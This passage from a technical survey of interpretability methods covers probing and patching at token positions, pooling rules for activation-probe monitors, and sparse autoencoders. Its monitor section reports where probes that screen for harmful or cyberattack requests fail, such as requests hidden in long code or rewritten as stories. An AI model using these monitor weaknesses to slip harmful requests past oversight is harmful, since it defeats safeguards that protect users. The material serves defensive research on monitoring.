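| OLMo 3 7B | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.36 |

Reading every token did better in four of the six models when measured by R², but reading the last token did better in five when measured by the size of the errors. The averages vary much more early in a sentence, when they cover only a few words, and explaining that variation raises R². Comparing R² across positions is therefore risky when the target changes with the position. Wang and colleagues did not test whether grammaticality itself is readable before the last token.

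### Testing whether the model uses the feature

Patching can show that a model uses the information at a position, which probes can't show. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied both methods to a vision transformer that counts shapes. They used one image with two shapes and another with only one of those shapes, in the same place. They copied the vector at the shared shape from the run on the two-shape image into the run on the one-shape image. In the middle layers, this changed the count from one to two, although the pixels at that patch were identical and probes there recovered the count poorly. In the last layers, probes at the shapes were over 90% accurate, but patching the same vectors had no effect.

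By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the class token with over 90% accuracy, but patching the token changed the model's count only in the last layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still bringing in counts from the image patches. If so, later layers would dilute the patched value, and the lack of an effect in the middle layers would not show that the model ignores the class token.

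The model may also use only part of the information at a position. In the transformers that extract digits, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the output positions receive from the token for D. Replacements from a problem with a different N or B never changed the answer, but replacements from a problem with a different D made the model give that problem's answer 99.8% of the time. So the token for D passes on D, not the quotient that probes could read at that token.

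Even when the model uses a vector, it may not use the directions that the probe relies on. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 9B as it judged statements under an instruction to answer falsely. Of the 100 SAE features that a truth probe weighted most, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's answer. Using longer lists, they then removed 23 features at a time. Removing features on both lists flipped 10.5% of answers, compared with 5.9% for features only on the probe's list and 1% for random features. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could read the carried digits in arithmetic, but pushing the activations along the probes' directions failed to change the carries correctly.

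A patch can also succeed for the wrong reason. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B problems in which a value b is the sum or difference of two digits. Replacing the whole vector at the end of b's equation changed the b that the model later wrote in 96% of pairs. So did replacing only the directions that encode the digit at that token. Replacing the directions for b, after removing their overlap with the digit directions, changed it in 2%. The model was using the digit at that position, not an already computed value of b.

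### Two copies of one fact

Patching single positions can miss a fact that the model stores at two positions. Consider an invented text, "The shop is closed, Ann said. Can I buy bread there?", and a second version with "open" in place of "closed". Suppose the model writes a "closed" feature at both the comma and the full stop, with strength 1 in the first version and 0 in the second. A head at the question mark attends only to these two positions, with a score of 4 where the strength is 1 and 0 where it is 0. It outputs the attention-weighted average of the strengths, and the model answers "no" if this is above 0.4. Patching either position alone from the "open" version into the "closed" one leaves the output at about 0.98, so the answer is still "no", but patching both lowers it to 0 and changes the answer.

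With both copies in place, each gets half the attention and the head's output is 1. If a researcher replaces the vector at the comma with the one from the "open" version, the comma's score drops to 0. The softmax then gives the full stop a weight of 54.6/55.6, or about 0.98, and the output barely changes.

| Replaced vectors | Output | Answer | Output with frozen attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
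| None | 1 | no | 1 |
| Comma | 0.98 | no | 0.5 |
| Full stop | 0.98 | no | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | yes | 0 |

If a model stores the same information at two positions, patching only one can leave the answer unchanged because attention shifts to the other copy. This would suggest that the model does not need the patched position, but patching both flips the answer. Freezing the attention weights, as researchers did when they traced sentiment to commas, prevents the shift and reveals both copies, since each then accounts for half of the output.

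The direction of the patch also matters. Inserting a single "closed" comma into the "open" version raises the output from 0 to 0.98 and changes the answer to "no". Either copy is sufficient and neither is necessary, but a test in one direction shows only one of these two facts.

Darade and Thorat found a similar pattern across layers when they blocked the output positions' attention to the token for D. Blocking it in layers 0 and 1 lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points, and blocking it in layers 2 to 9 lowered accuracy by 9. Blocking it in all ten layers lowered accuracy by 68, far more than the two drops combined, so each group of layers could partly compensate when the other was blocked.

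Showing that the model does not rely on other positions therefore requires patching them at the same time. Merin did this with problems that Qwen2.5-7B had to answer directly, without writing b first. A probe at the last token of the prompt identified b in up to 58% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing the most common value. To test whether the model carries b forward, Merin replaced the vectors at all five positions between b's equation and the token before the answer, in every layer at once. The answer changed to the one a carried b would produce in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced the token of one of the original digits.

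Those pairs had the same final answer, so the test could not have detected whether the five positions carried a finished answer. In pairs with different answers, the same replacement produced the other problem's answer in 8% of cases. The model does not carry b forward as a separate value, but it may weakly carry something that depends on b.

### Matching positions between two inputs

Patching assumes that position 5 in one text corresponds to position 5 in the other. If the second text reads "The shop is shut down, Ann said", its comma comes one token later than in the first, and patching by position number puts the vector for "down" where the vector for the comma should go. A large effect would then be due to this mismatch as much as to the fact.

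The simplest solution is to generate all texts from one template, using replacements with the same number of tokens. Alternatively, researchers can match tokens by role, such as "the comma after the first clause", and patch only those tokens. Matching by role is hard on a large scale because natural texts differ in length and structure.

### Circuits that differ by position

A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that does a task about as well as the whole network. Automatic methods for finding circuits score each connection by the estimated effect of patching it, but they usually add these scores over all positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two resulting errors. A connection that scores +10 at one token and −10 at another gets a total of zero and is left out of the circuit, although it matters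 at both. A connection that scores 1 at each of 20 tokens outranks one that scores 10 at the only token where it matters.

One test of how often this matters used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Adding the scores with their signs, instead of adding their absolute values, changed 17% of the top 1% of connections. Using different samples of the data changed only 4%.

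Their method scores every connection separately at every position. It estimates the effect on an output measure M, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", as

effect ≈ (z* − z) · ∇M

Here z is a head's output at position t, z* is its output after one replacement, and ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to z. The replacement can be the value at an earlier position, the key there, or the query at t. In the shop example, replacing only the comma's value lowers the head's output by 0.5, while replacing only its key leaves it unchanged, because both copies have the same value. Scoring the replacements separately would therefore reveal both copies, whereas patching the comma's whole vector reveals neither. However, the gradient is only an approximation and can still miss backups in later layers.

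For texts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues use a schema, a list of labelled spans that occur in the same order in every text. "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another can both fill the span labelled "subject". The method adds up the scores within each span, so a coarse schema can bring back the original problem. In one task, GPT-2 Small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. A language model wrote a schema that put all four digits of the first year into one span. When the researchers also gave it information about which tokens were most important for GPT-2's computation, it put the last two digits in a separate span, as the human-designed schema did, and small circuits matched the full model better.

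On that task, position-aware circuits used orders of magnitude fewer connections than ordinary ones and matched GPT-2's behaviour about as well. They also did better for their size on the other tasks. The method can't combine texts whose spans come in different orders, such as "The train is late. Lovely." and "Lovely, the train is late."

### A procedure for one feature

1. **Map where probes succeed.** Train the same kind of probe at every layer and at each matched position, including layer 0 and some positions that should have nothing to do with the feature. In a left-to-right model, mark the positions that come before the evidence, where a probe can at best predict.
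2. **Apply the controls.** Compare each score with layer 0 and an untrained network, and keep tokens as well as texts out of the training set. Use minimal pairs with the same token at the reading position, both to check a success and before treating a failure as absence.
3. **Patch sets of positions.** Patch t alone, then the other candidates together, then all of them. Do this in both directions, with attention free and with it frozen. Include a position that is known to matter, since a null result means little if the test could not have detected an effect.
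4. **State the claim at the level tested.** "A linear probe at the full stop in layer 12 separates sarcastic from sincere remarks" needs only the first two steps. "The model uses sarcasm from the full stop" also needs a patch there that changes the output through that feature. "The model uses it only from there" needs a joint patch of every other position that leaves the output alone.

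## How should probe scores from many positions be combined?

A monitor that screens every message to a chatbot must produce one result per message, although the harmful part may appear anywhere in the text. It therefore cannot rely on a map of the positions that hold a feature, as a researcher studying one feature can. It needs pooling, a rule that combines information from many positions into one vector or score. Each pooling rule assumes something about where the feature is.

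### Six rules

Let s[t] = w · h[l, t] be the score that a linear probe with direction w gives token t in a text of T tokens.

| Rule | Pooled score | Built-in assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | s[T] | the model has summed up the text by its end |
| Mean | (s[1] + … + s[T]) / T | every token carries some of the signal |
| Maximum | the largest s[t] | one token is enough |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest average of k adjacent scores | the signal fills a stretch of about k tokens |
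| Softmax | p[1] s[1] + … + p[T] s[T] | tokens with high scores deserve more weight |
| Attention | p[1] s[1] + … + p[T] s[T] | a learned vector can tell which tokens matter |

The last two rules differ only in their weights:

softmax: p[t] = exp(s[t]/τ) / (exp(s[1]/τ) + … + exp(s[T]/τ))

attention: p[t] = exp(q · h[l, t]) / (exp(q · h[l, 1]) + … + exp(q · h[l, T]))

The softmax rule approaches the mean of the scores when the temperature τ is very high, and the maximum when τ is very low. An attention probe learns a second vector, the query q, to set the weights, so a token can have a high score and still get little weight. The query is the same for every text, unlike the queries in a transformer's own attention heads. *ReLope* (2026), which predicts whether a model's answers are correct, starts q near zero. The probe therefore begins by weighting all tokens almost equally, as the mean does,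 and learns which ones to weight more.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared all six rules, with k = 40 and τ = 5.

### Pooling vectors or pooling scores

A researcher can pool the activation vectors and apply the probe to the result, or apply the probe to each token and pool the scores. If the probe is linear and the pooling is a mean, the order makes no difference, because the score of the average vector equals the average of the scores.

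For the maximum, it matters a great deal whether pooling happens before or after the probe is applied. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the maximum separately in each channel. Suppose a text has two tokens with vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the probe has weights (1, −1). The tokens score 2 and −2, so the maximum score is 2. Taking the maximum in each channel instead gives the vector (2, 2), which scores 0. This vector matches neither token, and its score no longer reflects the evidence at the first token.

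The researcher has a similar choice when training the probe. One option is to reduce each text to a single vector and train on that. Another is to have the probe score every token and train it by comparing the pooled score with the text's label. The probe then learns equally from all tokens if the scores are pooled by their mean, but only from the highest-scoring token if they are pooled by their maximum. A third option is to copy the text's label to every token, train a token-level probe and pool its scores afterwards. The earlier problem then returns, because the opening "Lovely" is labelled "sarcastic" before anything sarcastic has happened.

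### A short signal in a long text

Suppose a probe's scores on a 2,000-token text have a mean of 3 on ten adjacent tokens, perhaps a harmful request inside a long document, and a mean of −1 on the rest. For simplicity, assume the noise at each token is independent and has a standard deviation of 1.

The mean hardly notices. It is −1 without the request and, with it,

(10 × 3 + 1,990 × (−1)) / 2,000 = −0.98

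The difference is 0.02, while the standard error of the mean is 1/√2,000, or about 0.022.

Taking the maximum works much better. When ten positions score around 3, the highest score is typically about 4.5. But a text without the request has 2,000 chances to score high by chance, and its maximum is typically about 2.4. A threshold of 2 would therefore flag nearly every text without the request. A threshold of 3.4 flags about 1% of them and misses about 1.5% of the texts with the request.

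This floor rises with the length of the text. In a harmless text of a million tokens, the maximum is typically about 3.9, so the threshold of 3.4 produces a false alarm more than 99% of the time.

Taking a rolling mean over ten tokens before the maximum reduces the noise to 1/√10, or about 0.32. The window that covers the request averages 3, while the highest window in a text without the request averages about 0. A threshold of 1.5 makes practically no errors, even with a million tokens.

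The window doesn't have to match the signal's length exactly. With k = 40, the best window contains the ten signal tokens and 30 others, so it averages 0, compared with about −0.5 for the highest window in a harmless text. This margin is much smaller than with an exact match, but still larger than the noise. In real text, neighbouring scores tend to rise and fall together, so averaging removes less noise than in this example.

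### Signals that are spread out or come at the end

Now suppose the signal raises every score by 0.1, as a formal tone might. The mean rises from −1 to −0.9, a shift of more than four standard errors. The maximum also rises by 0.1, but it varies by about 0.3 from text to text, so the change is hard to see.

In a third case, the model summarizes the text at its final token, which scores 3, and all other tokens score −1. The table gives the approximate AUROC of each rule in the three cases, with ten-token windows and a softmax temperature of 1.

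| Rule | Ten tokens in the middle | Every token, weakly | Last token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.50 | 0.53 | over 0.99 |
| Mean | 0.74 | over 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Maximum | over 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Maximum of rolling means | over 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Softmax | over 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

Each of the simpler rules fails badly in some cases. The softmax is a reasonable compromise at this length, but its weights must sum to 1, so a longer text dilutes the signal.

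Attention probes have the same weakness. Suppose the learned query scores each of the ten signal tokens 5 points above the rest. Those tokens get 43% of the weight in a text of 2,000 tokens, and the pooled score rises from −1 to about 0.7. In a text of a million tokens they get 0.15%, and the pooled score is −0.99.

### From short prompts to a million tokens

Google DeepMind encountered this problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short prompts only, because the activations from a full set of long prompts do not fit in the training chips' memory. They also set the thresholds on short prompts. To test the probes on long prompts, they hid harmful requests at the start, end or near the end of a large body of code. The harmless long prompts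 averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Some of their rules are not among the six above. A MultiMax probe has several scoring directions, called heads, and sums each head's maximum score over the text. The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted mean within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest mean. A third rule takes the maximum of an exponential moving average, which gives half the weight to the current token, a quarter to the one before, and so on.

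| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Rolling attention | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Linear, maximum of moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |

The results closely match the worked example. The mean and the attention probe miss a short request among hundreds of thousands of other tokens. The maximum rules find it, but their scores have a high floor, which rises further when twenty heads each contribute a maximum. The moving average covers only about three tokens in practice, so it also lets through a lot of noise. The rolling attention probe keeps both errors low, even though it was trained without long prompts.

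In Kramár and colleagues' figures, the attention probe raises no false alarms on long inputs and misses most attacks, although they write that it triggers too often. The probe can learn to handle long inputs, since training on them cut the misses to 1.34%, but that training cost 22 times as much.

The team chose the rolling attention probe for further work, though it was not best on every test. It missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The linear probe with the moving average missed only 14.15% of these, but it flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The team's overall score weighted ordinary false alarms ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and a different weighting could favour a different probe.

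### High stakes across a whole conversation

A request for exploit code can be a few words long. Whether a conversation could lead to serious harm often depends on who is asking, what they plan to do and what has already happened.

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect such high-stakes conversations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. GPT-4o wrote the training texts, most of which were between 20 and 200 words long. They tested the probes on six other data sets, including medical dialogues, tool use and people's conversations with chatbots.

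The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, with only small differences between them. The attention probe averaged an AUROC of 0.916 over the six sets. A classifier that used only word frequencies did far worse, so the attention probe was not just detecting particular words. The last-token probe was consistently poor. The two maximum rules came close to the best only on one set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may be enough to classify a dialogue. That set had only 86 test examples, so this result is weak evidence.

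The researchers suggest that stakes depend on every token and that only the three best rules take all tokens into account. This fits the case of a weak signal on every token. But the vector at the last token can also contain information from all earlier tokens. The failure of the probe at that position suggests that the model does not store a summary of the stakes there in a form that the probe can use on new kinds of text.

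Even the attention probe sometimes depended on single words. It flagged a message about taking a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not after the researchers removed "emergency". In another prompt, the word "jammer" scored as high-stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as harmless. Putting a request for ways to harass people after a request for a Barcelona itinerary could also lower the score.

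### Asking for more than one window

Chemists and biologists use many of the same terms as people who ask for help with weapons, so a rule that uses the highest score can flag a harmless discussion because of one technical word. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. Their probe averages the scores in every window of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest window scores. Training also penalizes the probe if the high-scoring windows of a harmless text vary a lot.

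At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts, the method's detection rate for harmful exchanges was 35.55% higher than that of strong earlier probes that also work as the text arrives.

A comparison on chemical weapons shows how much each part contributes. The metric is AUROC with the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic scale, so it mostly reflects performance when false alarms are rare. With Llama 3.1 8B, a softmax over the windows scored 78.9%, the average of the top eight scored 81.0%, and adding the penalty raised that to 81.7%. The gain for this model is uncertain because the top-eight scores varied by almost three points between training runs. The other two models also improved, by one to three points.

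The eight windows overlap, so they may not be eight separate pieces of evidence. Eight neighbouring windows cover only 23 tokens, and in the worked example the burst of ten tokens would be enough to raise the scores of all eight. Much of the protection against a single technical word must therefore come from averaging over the 16 tokens in each window, which the softmax version also does.

In this comparison, the penalty always worked better when He and colleagues applied it only to harmless texts. Applying it to harmful texts as well sometimes gave a worse result than no penalty. The rolling attention probe on Gemma 2, for example, fell from 72.4% to 67.9%. The researchers point out that a harmful exchange may have evidence in several places, such as an opening request and a later follow-up, with ordinary text in between.

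The rolling attention probe that DeepMind favoured did worst in this comparison, at 70.1% with Llama. This may be because the tasks differ. DeepMind hid a brief request in up to a million tokens of unrelated code, so a single window could hold all the evidence. The weapons exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens, and many return to their subject throughout, so keeping only the highest-scoring window ignores most of the evidence.

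On the six data sets from McKenzie and colleagues, where texts average about 300 tokens, the new method scored up to 1.4% lower than the best older probe. If evidence of the stakes is spread over the whole conversation, selecting windows discards useful tokens.

### One model, three behaviours

Comparing pooling rules across studies is difficult because the models, layers and training data also differ. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested last-token, mean and attention pooling on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, for three behaviours. They fitted the directions for attention pooling by logistic regression, and the others either by logistic regression or by subtracting one class's average vector from the other's.

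| Probe | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 0.774 (mean) | 0.879 (last token) |
| Other probes that read every token | 0.755 and 0.737 | below the last-token probes, except attention |
| Last-token probes on high stakes | 0.687 and 0.686 | — |

The figures are AUROCs on texts unlike the training data. On high stakes they agree with McKenzie and colleagues, in a much smaller model.

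The order reverses on the sycophancy data set because of how the data set is built. For example, a professor says that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant replies either "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany" or the same sentence ending in "Kyrgyzstan". The two replies are identical until the country, so averaging mixes one informative word with many uninformative ones. The attention probe stayed competitive because it learned to put more weight on that word, giving it 38% of the total in one example.

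The last-token rule worked here because the evidence is at the end of the reply, even though the reply may contain no summary. A different rule might well work better for a reply that began with the country and then described its climate.

For deception, no rule was clearly best. On the two test sets combined, mean pooling with logistic regression scored 0.722. A last-token probe scored 0.696 when it used the difference between class averages, but only 0.571 with logistic regression. How the direction was fitted mattered more than which of the two best rules was used. Bajwa and Poesio also used a mean-pooled probe to choose the layer, which may have given mean pooling a small advantage on all three behaviours.

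### When is the last token enough?

In *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026), linear probes became more accurate at each successive position of the four tested. Pooling the whole sequence did no better, or only slightly better, than probing the last of these positions. The paper's explanation is that a late vector already contains information from earlier tokens, while pooling mixes in early vectors that contain less. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues instead that pooling can recover information that no single position keeps, because each vector compresses and filters the context.

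Both can happen, depending on the feature and on where the text stops. *ReLope* also found that the last token was the best single position for predicting whether the model answers correctly. Training gives a model a reason to gather what it needs for an answer at the position where it must give one, but no comparable reason to summarise the tone of a paragraph at whatever word comes last.

The largest comparison of pooling rules is *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), which tested 19 rules on 17 concepts, such as academic tone, hedging and politeness, in three models. Most passages were 300 to 500 tokens long. Agarwal pooled the vectors first, then trained a linear probe on the result. The best rule, an average taken in two stages, had a mean AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token.

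That gap is small partly because it is averaged over easy and very hard concepts. On six concepts every rule scored above 0.90, and on several others hardly any rule beat chance. On the six of intermediate difficulty, the two-stage average led by 0.042 to 0.113. Fitting passages to a fixed length may also leave some ending mid-sentence, where a summary is less likely than at a full stop.

Agarwal found that changing how the direction was fitted moved the AUROC by 0.15, about ten times as much as the average effect of changing the pooling rule. Varying both at once therefore makes it easy to attribute a change in AUROC to the wrong one.

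Results are also mixed for short sentences. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* looked for environmental, social and governance topics, and found that the last token worked best for environmental topics and the maximum in each channel worked best for the other two. One suggested reason is that the environmental task was easy enough for the last token to hold a good summary, while the harder tasks depended on a few strong signals. For probes on whole stories, *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports that averaging did poorly, probably because it included too many uninformative tokens, and that softmax weights had the opposite problem of often concentrating on a single token.

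### Using a direction at a position where nobody fitted it

Every rule except using only the last token's score applies the same probe direction at many positions. This assumes that the same direction represents a feature at a full stop as at a noun or a name.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted directions for truthfulness and sentiment at the last token of each text. They then used these directions to score new texts, taking either the score at the last token or the highest score over all relevant tokens. In a third version, they averaged each text's vectors and fitted a new direction to the averages.

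| Concept | Model | AUROC at last token | Change with maximum | Change with mean, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma 3 12B | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma 3 12B | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

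The maximum was worse in all six cases. The refitted mean was slightly better for sentiment, though not significantly, and slightly worse for truthfulness. The researchers suggest that reviews express sentiment throughout, so averaging does no harm.

Sadeghi and Becker conclude that a direction fitted at the last token does not transfer to every other token. They never fitted a direction to all the tokens, so they do not conclude that scoring every token is a bad idea.

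Taking the maximum score across positions can hide the difference between true and false answers. Suppose that at the final full stop, a direction gives a score of 2 for true answers and 0 for false ones, but at names it gives about 3 for both because it overlaps with something else the model stores there. If every answer contains a name, the maximum is about 3 whether the answer is true or false.

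Taking the maximum could also account for part of the loss, because even a direction that transferred perfectly would have more chances of an accidental high score as the text got longer. Taking the ordinary mean of the scores from the last-token direction would have helped separate the two causes, but the study does not include that test.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tested whether probes transfer between two specific positions. They had a model answer trivia questions, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer, and trained small nonlinear probes on the vector at that word to detect whether the word correctly labeled the answer. They balanced the data so that neither the answer nor the added word was enough by itself to decide this.

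They then used the same probes at the last token of the answer, without adding a word. The probe remained well above chance with Gemma 2 2B but was near chance with Llama 3.2 3B, and no probe gave a significant result with Qwen2.5 3B.

The last token may still carry the information despite the Llama result. Bhandari and colleagues trained a probe directly on that token to tell correct from incorrect answers, and it reached an AUROC of 0.75. Some of that score may come from cues that the balanced data excluded, such as the length of the answer. The two probes also learned different tasks, because the end of the answer has no added word to compare with the facts.

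Changing the pooling rule can cause a similar failure even when the positions stay the same. Kramár and colleagues trained one probe with attention weights and then scored texts with MultiMax. It raised false alarms on 43.97% of the long harmless prompts, compared with 7.76% for a probe that also used MultiMax in training. With attention weights, a high score on a harmless token has little effect on the result if the token gets little weight. MultiMax takes the maximum without using those weights, so that one score can cause a false alarm.

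## Why do sparse autoencoders trained on single positions miss features of longer spans?

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled texts, so it could find span features that nobody was looking for. But a standard SAE learns from one vector at a time, and many of the features it finds concern single words or short phrases.

### A loss that adds up over positions

Let x[t] stand for the vector h[l, t] at the layer under study. An SAE turns it into a code z[t], which lists a strength for each dictionary entry, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the vector as D z[t], where D is the dictionary of directions. Training on T tokens minimises

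loss = (1/T) × sum over t of ( |x[t] − D z[t]|² + λ R(z[t]) )

The first term is the reconstruction error. R is the sparsity penalty, often the sum of the strengths, and λ sets its weight. Some SAEs limit the number of active entries instead. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths at every token, while a BatchTopK SAE keeps k per token on average across a batch.

The code z[t] depends only on x[t], and each term in the sum involves only one position. Shuffling the vectors of a whole collection of texts would therefore leave the loss unchanged, and training software often does shuffle them. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) collect tokens in a buffer of about 128,000 and sample batches of 4,096 from it, so the SAE has no information about which vectors were neighbours.

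### Compressing a table one row at a time

A Spanish text of 500 tokens produces a table of 500 rows, and every row may contain the information that the text is in Spanish. A standard SAE works like a program that compresses each row separately and so has to store "Spanish" 500 times, whereas a program that compresses the whole table can store "Spanish, rows 1 to 500" once. The SAE also cannot use the fact that a long English passage almost never turns into the middle of a long Chinese one from one token to the next.

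The repetition uses up the limited number of active entries. With k = 20 active entries per position, a text of 500 tokens has 10,000 active strengths, and an entry that stays on throughout uses 500 of them. Twenty such entries, for language, topic, genre, tone and so on, would leave none for the individual words.

However, paying the cost 500 times is not in itself a reason to leave a feature out, because each payment also reduces the error at that token. Suppose an entry's direction has length 1, is perpendicular to the other active directions, and is present in the vector with strength a. If R is the sum of the strengths, this entry adds

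(a − z)² + λz

to the loss. The best choice is z = a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 2, a Spanish passage might look like this:

| Token | Strength of "Spanish" in the vector | Strength in the SAE's code |
|---|---|---|
| Vamos | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| al | 0.7 | 0 |
| parque | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| con | 0.9 | 0 |
| amigos | 1.6 | 0.6 |

All five vectors contain the feature, but the entry is active for only some of them. Someone looking at these activations might mistake the entry for a detector of Spanish content words. In a TopK SAE, the cutoff depends on the other entries' activations, so the entry is zero wherever 20 others are stronger. The objective can therefore keep a span feature in the dictionary but leave its entry inactive at some positions in the span.

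An autoencoder that could look back at earlier positions might activate a "Spanish" feature once, at the first word that reveals the language, and no language feature again until the language changes. Each token's code would then represent what is new at that token. But because such an autoencoder computes across positions, it could become as hard to interpret as the attention layers it is supposed to explain.

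MLPs process one vector at a time, which is one defence of training sparse autoencoders on single positions, but attention heads can use information from other positions. The same vector could therefore mean different things in two texts, as long as a later layer can resolve the ambiguity.

### Entries labelled as sarcasm

Standard SAEs do contain some span features, including entries for particular languages, which the models rely on to predict text, and entries whose labels mention sarcasm. Besides the one for Llama, Neuronpedia lists an entry in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small labelled "words related to satire, humor, sarcasm, and irony", which is active at 1.154% of tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) reports an entry for humorous, sarcastic and ironic content in a standard SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B. It was about 55 times as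 active when the model was told to answer theatrically as when it was told to be subdued.

Such entries can exist because attention may already have gathered the evidence into one token's vector. Their labels still need checking. The GPT-2 entry's direction raises the model's scores for next tokens such as "rhetorical", "mockery" and "understatement". People use these words more to discuss irony than to be ironic, so the entry may respond to texts about satire. A second automatic label on the same page, which mentions discussions and critiques, supports this reading.

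Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that, in the set of SAEs this entry belongs to, 35% to 45% of the entries largely rebuild common single tokens and almost 70% rebuild common pairs. In layer 8, 76% of the entries responded to at least one token with no other text before it. The minority of entries that responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens had more interesting meanings.

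Dooms and Wilhelm attribute this to the training data. Some short sequences occur millions of times more often than others, so an SAE can reduce its total error most by reconstructing the common ones well. Their test may overstate the problem, because an entry that responds to one token in isolation is not necessarily only about that token. For example, an entry for Spanish text should also respond to "perro" on its own.

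*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) avoids this difficulty by measuring how concentrated an entry's activity is. Of the entries that ranked highest as candidates for reasoning features, 30% to 78% had more than half of their activation on just 30 different tokens, depending on the model, layer and data set. Such an entry could be detecting words that are common in reasoning, such as "therefore".

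### The assumption of independent positions

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that the standard objective contains an assumption about text. They treat training as a search for the most probable codes, given the vectors. By Bayes' rule, and leaving out a constant,

−log P(codes | vectors) = −log P(vectors | codes) − log P(codes)

The reconstruction error corresponds to the first term on the right and the sparsity penalty to the second. The penalty is a sum over positions, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so

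P(z[1], …, z[T]) ∝ exp(−λ R(z[1])) × … × exp(−λ R(z[T]))

A product with one factor per position means that the codes at different positions are independent. Because the factors all have the same form, the codes also have the same distribution at every position. In particular, the number of active entries should have the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end. The proof also covers TopK and BatchTopK, because their limits add up over positions too.

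Suppose 10% of the tokens in a collection are Spanish. If positions were independent, the chance that five tokens in a row are all Spanish would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. In real text the chance is nearly one in ten, because Spanish words mostly appear together in Spanish passages.

The assumption describes what the objective favours, but the data can lead to codes that violate it. If five neighbouring vectors all contain "Spanish", the encoder can activate the same entry for all five. So although the proof shows that training doesn't reward consistency between neighbours, their codes may still be consistent.

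Lubana and colleagues also prove that inconsistency must appear under certain conditions. Suppose the vectors around some point vary in m independent directions, but the SAE can use only K entries at a time, where K is smaller than m. A fixed set of K entries can rebuild only a K-dimensional part of this variation, so the SAE has to switch to different entries for nearby vectors to keep the error low everywhere. Two tokens in the same passage can then have similar vectors but different active features.

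Measurements on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B contradict both parts of the assumption. To estimate how many directions are in use at a given place in the text, the researchers took the vectors at that place from many texts, scaled them to length 1 and computed

dimensionality = 1 / (average squared dot product between the vectors of two texts)

The estimate equals k if the vectors are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions. It rose steadily through the text but stayed nearly constant when the positions within each text were shuffled. A later token therefore seems to need more features than an early one, but a TopK SAE allows both the same number.

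To test independence, they measured how much of a vector's variance can be rebuilt by combining earlier vectors from the same text. Vectors from 500 earlier tokens accounted for up to 80% of it. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 channels, 500 random vectors would account for about 22% by chance. The chance level for real activations is probably higher, because they favour some directions over others.

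Individual SAE entries show the same continuity. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) reports that after an entry activates, the following vectors stay more aligned with its direction than usual. This alignment lasted longer in natural documents than in sequences of sentences from unrelated documents. Adding a weighted copy of the earlier activations to an SAE's reconstruction of later vectors lowered the error when the activations came from the same document, but not when they came from the shuffled sequences. The standard codes had therefore left out some of the information that carries over from earlier tokens.

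### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues propose a replacement that they call Temporal Feature Analysis. It describes each vector as the sum of a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new:

x[t] ≈ D p[t] + D n[t]

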